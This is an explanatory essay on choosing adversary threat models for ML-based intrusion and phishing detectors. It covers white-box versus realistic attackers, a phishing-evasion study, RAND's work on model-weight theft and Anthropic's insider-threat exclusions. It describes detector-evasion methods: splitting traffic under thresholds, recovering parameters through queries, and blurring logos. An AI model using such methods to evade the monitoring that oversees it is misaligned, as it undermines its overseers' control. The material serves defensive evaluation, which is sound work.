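The training data for a commercial detector is harder to steal because, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, the vendor keeps it on its own network, out of reach of someone who has broken into a customer's. But the detector itself is easier to obtain, since the attacker can buy a copy. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that a purchased copy allows unlimited queries, even if its parameters stay hidden. If the vendor ships the same model to everyone, an attack developed on one copy may work against many organizations.

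The purchased copy may differ from the one in use. Apruzzese and colleagues mention non-standard configurations, which the attacker probably doesn't know about. Suppose the invented detector comes with a threshold of 12 and the target organization has lowered it to 10. A flow of 20 kB in 20 seconds scores 12, so it passes on the purchased copy but triggers an alert on the organization's network. An attacker who allows a two-point margin for such differences would send 16 kB at a time and need 30 flows instead of 24.

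Some detectors learn each customer's normal traffic after installation, so a newly purchased copy lacks the parameters that matter. This makes recordings of the target's traffic more useful to an eavesdropper, who can train the purchased copy on them. The resulting detector has the same features and algorithm as the target's, and probably similar parameters. An outsider can therefore learn much of what the insider knows without access to the organization's model file.

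## Choosing which adversary to defend against

A company that buys a network detector could test it against an intruder who has only recordings of traffic, a purchased copy of the detector, or the exact parameters in use. These tests cost different amounts and lead to different repairs. Many researchers would test against an adversary who knows everything about the detector. Others object that observed attackers used simple tricks that required little knowledge of the model.

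### The case for a strong adversary

Security engineers generally assume that the enemy knows the system, a principle named after Auguste Kerckhoffs for a work he published in 1883. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. The paper calls it unreasonable to assume that a defense's algorithm will stay secret, even if the attacker can't see the model.

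A design makes a poor secret because many people know it and it is hard to replace. If an employee tells an intruder which features a detector uses, the company has to design a new detector, whereas it can replace a leaked encryption key in seconds. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that when a system relies on obscurity, a leak puts all of its robustness at risk.

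Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender still keeps a key secret, but a white-box adversary knows the detector's parameters as well as its design. Assuming a white-box adversary therefore goes further than the principle, although the parameters would make a poor key anyway. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret if, at a minimum, the defender can easily replace it and an adversary cannot extract it by querying the system. The parameters only partly meet the first condition, because retraining on similar traffic produces similar parameters. They fail the second if outsiders can see scores, since 29 queries are enough to recover the parameters of a linear detector with 28 features.

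A random number that the defense redraws for each input meets both conditions but isn't necessarily useful. If the flow meter draws a new timeout between 15 and 30 seconds for every flow, an intruder who knows the range can pause for 31 seconds and split the record every time.

Testing against a strong adversary also saves work, because the result applies to every adversary whose capabilities are a subset of the strong one's, provided the testers find the strong adversary's best attacks.

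Another reason to test against strong adversaries is that past defenses have failed, including those that Athalye and colleagues defeated in 2018. NIST also cites a paper that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 defenses.

Worst-case tests can help even someone who doesn't expect an attack. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would reveal the failure with probability

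$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.001.$$

An adversary who deliberately searches for failures is more likely to find one than bad luck is to cause one. If a powerful adversary can't find a failure, that is good evidence that ordinary bad luck won't cause one either.

### What an evaluation has to state

According to Carlini and colleagues, an evaluation should state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise nobody can test the claim properly. "This detector is robust" is trivially false if the adversary may edit the parameters, and impossible to refute if the vendor can rule out any successful attack afterward. For images, researchers often limit how far the altered input $x'$ may lie from the original $x$:

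$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference between two images. An attack that exceeds $\varepsilon$ doesn't break the defense, although it may show that the defense is of little practical use.

Testers have to try to defeat the particular defense they are evaluating, within the stated limits. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks against other defenses. Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying an attacker who doesn't know that the defense exists.

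More recent work takes the same position. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* explains that white-box evaluation became the most common because it allows the strongest attacks and so measures robustness most accurately. *Physical AI*, a survey published in October 2026, adds that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and can't be compared directly across different threat models.

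Carlini and colleagues also concede that the usual restriction on changes to an image is "highly limited" as a description of real threats. They acknowledge that an attacker may have little financial motive to confuse a self-driving car, a common example in the literature. They expect a paper on protecting one spam filter from outsiders to need a very different evaluation from a paper on the worst-case safety of a car's vision.

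One of their arguments doesn't carry over well to network traffic. They say that a model that fails under small, bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. But a bounded change to a row of features may correspond to no possible traffic, and an intruder who can only send packets couldn't use such a change.

According to Athalye and colleagues, the adversary in any compelling threat model should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. Many intruders on an office network would not meet these requirements, particularly query access.

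### The case for a realistic adversary

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), by researchers from universities and industry, argues that actual attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore given defenses against adversarial machine learning a low priority. It recommends that threat models account for what an attack costs.

Slides for their conference talk make the economic argument that any attack will succeed with enough resources, so a defense can only increase the resources required. A real attacker chooses the method that takes the fewest resources to reach the goal, and a real defender deals with the most likely threats first.

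Whether making an attack more demanding protects a system depends on which resource the attacker needs more of. Athalye and colleagues seem to reject this kind of protection when they say that robustness has not increased if producing an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. They are right about computing time, which costs an attacker almost nothing. But an attack that needs 560 days of test flows on the target's network instead of 56 gives the operators much longer to notice it, and they will probably have replaced the detector before it ends.

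The number of queries an attack uses doesn't measure how long it takes. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their own expertise. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the third-place team's approach despite the extra queries.

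For the intruder with the laptop, alerts are probably more expensive than queries. Suppose that faster transfers always score higher, and that the intruder looks for the fastest one that passes. With $q$ test flows and at most $a$ alerts, the intruder can tell apart

$$\sum_{i=0}^{a} \binom{q}{i}$$

ranges of speed. Ten tests and any number of alerts give 1,024 ranges, because the intruder can halve the interval each time. With three alerts the number falls to 176. With one alert it is only 11, because the intruder has to start slowly and speed up step by step until the alarm goes off. A threat model that counts only queries would treat these three intruders as equal.

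Research papers seldom measure any of this. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labor. The papers also tended to study a model by itself, while companies usually surround a model with other checks. At Facebook, for example, spam has to pass several layers of checks, and the first ones are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries.

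### One hundred phishing pages

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues studied what attackers do in practice using data from a security company's phishing detector, which compares images of web pages. They examined pages from July 2022 for which the model's output was uncertain. According to NIST, they found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such pages, and the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of mathematical optimization.

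Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reproduce the counts in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* The most common trick, on 25 pages, was to change the style of the company's name. The phishers had blurred the logo on 23 pages, cropped images on 20, left out the company's name on 16 and used masking on only three. The full set of counts adds up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks.

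The 100 pages show what some phishers do, but they don't establish how many do it or that 2% of the uncertain pages were adversarial. According to the slides, the month had about 9,000 uncertain samples, not 4,600, and the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The team then examined a small subset of the rest.

The tricks are also inferences, because two researchers looked at each page and guessed how it had confused the detector. Yuan and colleagues point out that only the phisher could confirm the guess, and that a blurry logo might just be a bad copy.

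Another problem with the sample is that every page in it had made the detector uncertain. If a phisher had used gradients to produce a page that the detector confidently accepted as harmless, that page would not have been in the sample. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks work, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The team also searched the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. But the victim of a successful evasion often can't tell how the attacker found it. When the researchers ask in their slides whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

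Other evidence supports this. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020, the identity verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors say a New Jersey man later wore wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. In 2026, *TraceScope*, which presents a new phishing detector, reported that existing visual detectors caught at most about 12% of phishing pages without a logo.

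An attacker who fools the model may still not reach the goal. Yuan and colleagues showed web pages to 470 people and found that phishing pages that had slipped past the company's detector were easier for people to recognize than ordinary phishing pages. A threat model that ends at the model's output would count these as complete successes. (Three of the four kinds of alteration that the researchers made themselves fooled people about as well as unaltered phishing did, so human caution is not a dependable second layer.)

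For network detectors, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argue that gradient attacks are impractical. The 2026 paper says that real attackers have no white-box access and can't query the detector, and that defenses against gradient attacks bring little benefit for the resources they require. Both papers cite *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* for its observation about real attackers, so they don't add independent evidence on that point.

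An attacker may not need gradients to do what a gradient attack does. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an adversary who tries random changes and keeps the best one, and treats this as much the same strategy as a gradient attack, with a less efficient search. Testing a defense only against gradient attacks might miss this attacker, and dismissing gradient attacks as unrealistic might miss a weakness that this attacker can also exploit.

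Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues call the findings of the papers they criticize "still significant". They disagree more directly with Carlini and colleagues, because they see value in defenses that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, who are more common.

### Two ways to spend the same money

An invented example shows how the two positions lead to different decisions. A company can afford a defense that mainly stops outsiders or one that mainly stops insiders, but not both. It expects 20 theft attempts a year by outsiders and one every ten years by an insider, and each successful theft costs $50,000.

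| Defense | Outsiders succeed | Insiders succeed | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 90% | $304,500 |
| First | 5% | 80% | $54,000 |
| Second | 25% | 40% | $252,000 |

The last column adds up, over each type of adversary $a$, the number of attempts $n_a$, the chance of success $V_d(a)$ against defense $d$, and the loss $L_a$ from each success:

$$\sum_a n_a\, V_d(a)\, L_a.$$

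The second defense is better in the worst case, because it holds the strongest adversary to 40%. The first minimizes the expected loss, unless insiders steal more valuable files and each of their thefts costs more than $5 million.

The expected loss depends on $n_a$, and few companies know how often insiders try to steal from them. Past incidents help with the estimate only if someone noticed them. The defense can also change the numbers, because once the first defense stops most outsiders, some of them may bribe an insider. The worst-case rule needs no such estimates, but it ignores the 20 attempts a year that the company knows about.

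The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because a white-box test and a budget decision serve different purposes. The test shows how much of the detector's security depends on the adversary's ignorance. The company can then decide whether that ignorance is likely to last and how much it would cost to secure the detector without relying on it.

### Who might steal a model's weights?

AI companies now face this choice over their models' weights (the learned parameters). The research organization RAND (2024) published a report on protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's restrictions and without paying to train it.

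RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, meaning roughly their resources and skills. Its five categories run from small opportunistic efforts to the highest-priority operations of powerful states, and RAND describes them as thresholds on a continuum. It then lists attack vectors. The researchers usually wanted evidence that someone had used a vector successfully in the real world before including it. They also accepted vectors that most of the experts who commented on them considered new but likely, and some that several experts vouched for without public evidence. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, counts 38 vectors in nine groups.

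For each vector, experts estimated how feasible it would be for attackers in each category, and RAND averaged and rounded their estimates to produce scores. This applies the idea that an adversary's capability determines which vectors are open to it. But the scores are judgments, and the 32 experts RAND interviewed sometimes disagreed significantly. Most of those who gave feedback on the scores commented on only a minority of the vectors.

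Insiders are also hard to place on a single scale, because an employee with a login may have very little money and still be able to do something a rich outsider can't. Only two of the 32 experts specialized in insider threats.

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing when someone takes a copy. A small detector lacks this protection. The invented one with two features has only two weights and a threshold, which an insider could memorize.

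RAND's June 2024 revision was minor, but its later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extends the approach to ideas about how to build models. It lists 44 attack vectors and again uses five levels of attacker. Some of these ideas can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so limits on copying files can't protect them.

#### Which insiders a company promises to stop

Anthropic, an AI company, keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards that models need as they become more capable (Anthropic, 2026). Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards include a standard for protecting model weights from theft. The policy originally explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from that standard. On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 expanded the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised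 insiders. The standard therefore did not cover a skilled engineer who steals the weights without any government's help. By implication, it still covered insiders who were neither sophisticated nor state-compromised.

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect the same month, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. A critic could say that the company weakened its promise just as it had to keep it. The company may also have doubted that it could stop such insiders and preferred to say so. Either way, outsiders could see which adversary it had stopped promising to withstand, which a vaguer standard would have hidden.

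A company can make theft harder for sophisticated insiders without guaranteeing that it can stop them. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which it called non-binding, included two measures that could do this: requiring several people to authorize access to model weights, and hiring outside experts to simulate insider attacks.

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May 26. The log entries for these versions don't mention the exclusion, so the log alone doesn't show whether it still applies.

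### Why the adversary needs a date

A description of an adversary can become outdated even if the adversary gains no new access. NIST says that recent black-box methods can evade a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000, and that researchers are still trying to reduce that number. Each improvement helps everyone who can run the published software, including people who couldn't have invented the method.

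In the running example, an intruder who sends ten test flows a day needs 560 queries, or 56 days, to find the boundary of the linear detector with 28 features, and the operators retrain it every 30 days. Suppose someone publishes a program that needs only 250 queries. The same intruder, with the same laptop and the same ten flows a day, would finish in 25 days. Only $I$ in the triple $(I, O, B)$ has changed, because it now includes a better method.

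Such a program can also make skill less important, since someone who has never heard of a decision boundary could start it and read the result a few weeks later. A threat model that excludes an attack because "only experts can do this" should therefore state when that was true. RAND's feasibility scores should also be cited with their date, since they record what experts believed in 2024.

AI models can themselves increase an adversary's capability. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A grade based only on a state's own resources would underestimate what it could do with such a model.

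Dates also matter because an attack that was practical last year may no longer be practical if the operators have since removed the scoring interface or started retraining weekly.

### A capability statement for the detector

The following statement describes the adversary that the company in the running example wants its detector to withstand. The adversary's goal is to copy files to an outside server without being stopped. The figures are invented, and a real company would need evidence for its own.

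| Part | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2026. The company reviews the statement every six months, and whenever someone publishes a cheaper attack. | Methods improve even if access stays the same. |
| Information | The adversary knows the features, the learning algorithm, the flow meter's timeout, the retraining dates and all the defenses, but not the current parameters or threshold. | Manuals and purchased copies reveal the design. Retraining changes the parameters every month. |
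| Access | The adversary can send, delay and split traffic from one office laptop, and notices when the firewall cuts a connection. The adversary can't read the model file, stored recordings or other people's traffic. | Malicious software on one laptop gives an intruder this much. |
| Budget | Ten test flows a day for 30 days, one alert, and 1% of the training traffic. | Analysts inspect a laptop after its first alert. The training software limits each machine to 1% of the data. |
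| Exclusions | Anyone who can change the model, the threshold or the alerts, and any insider who can read the model file. | The first group can delete alerts whatever the model does. Access logs and a rule that two people must approve each access deal with the second. |

The company should still test the detector against an insider who has the parameters, and report the result separately without guaranteeing any protection against that insider. If the insider can move ten times as much data as the adversary in the table, most of the protection depends on keeping the parameter file secret, and the two-person rule is justified.

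With a budget of 300 test flows and one alert, the intruder can tell apart 301 ranges of speed and will almost certainly find one that passes. The company therefore can't promise that the detector will stop the files from leaving, only that it will limit how fast they leave. For example, the company could test the claim that this adversary can't copy more than 50 megabytes a day from one laptop without raising an alert.
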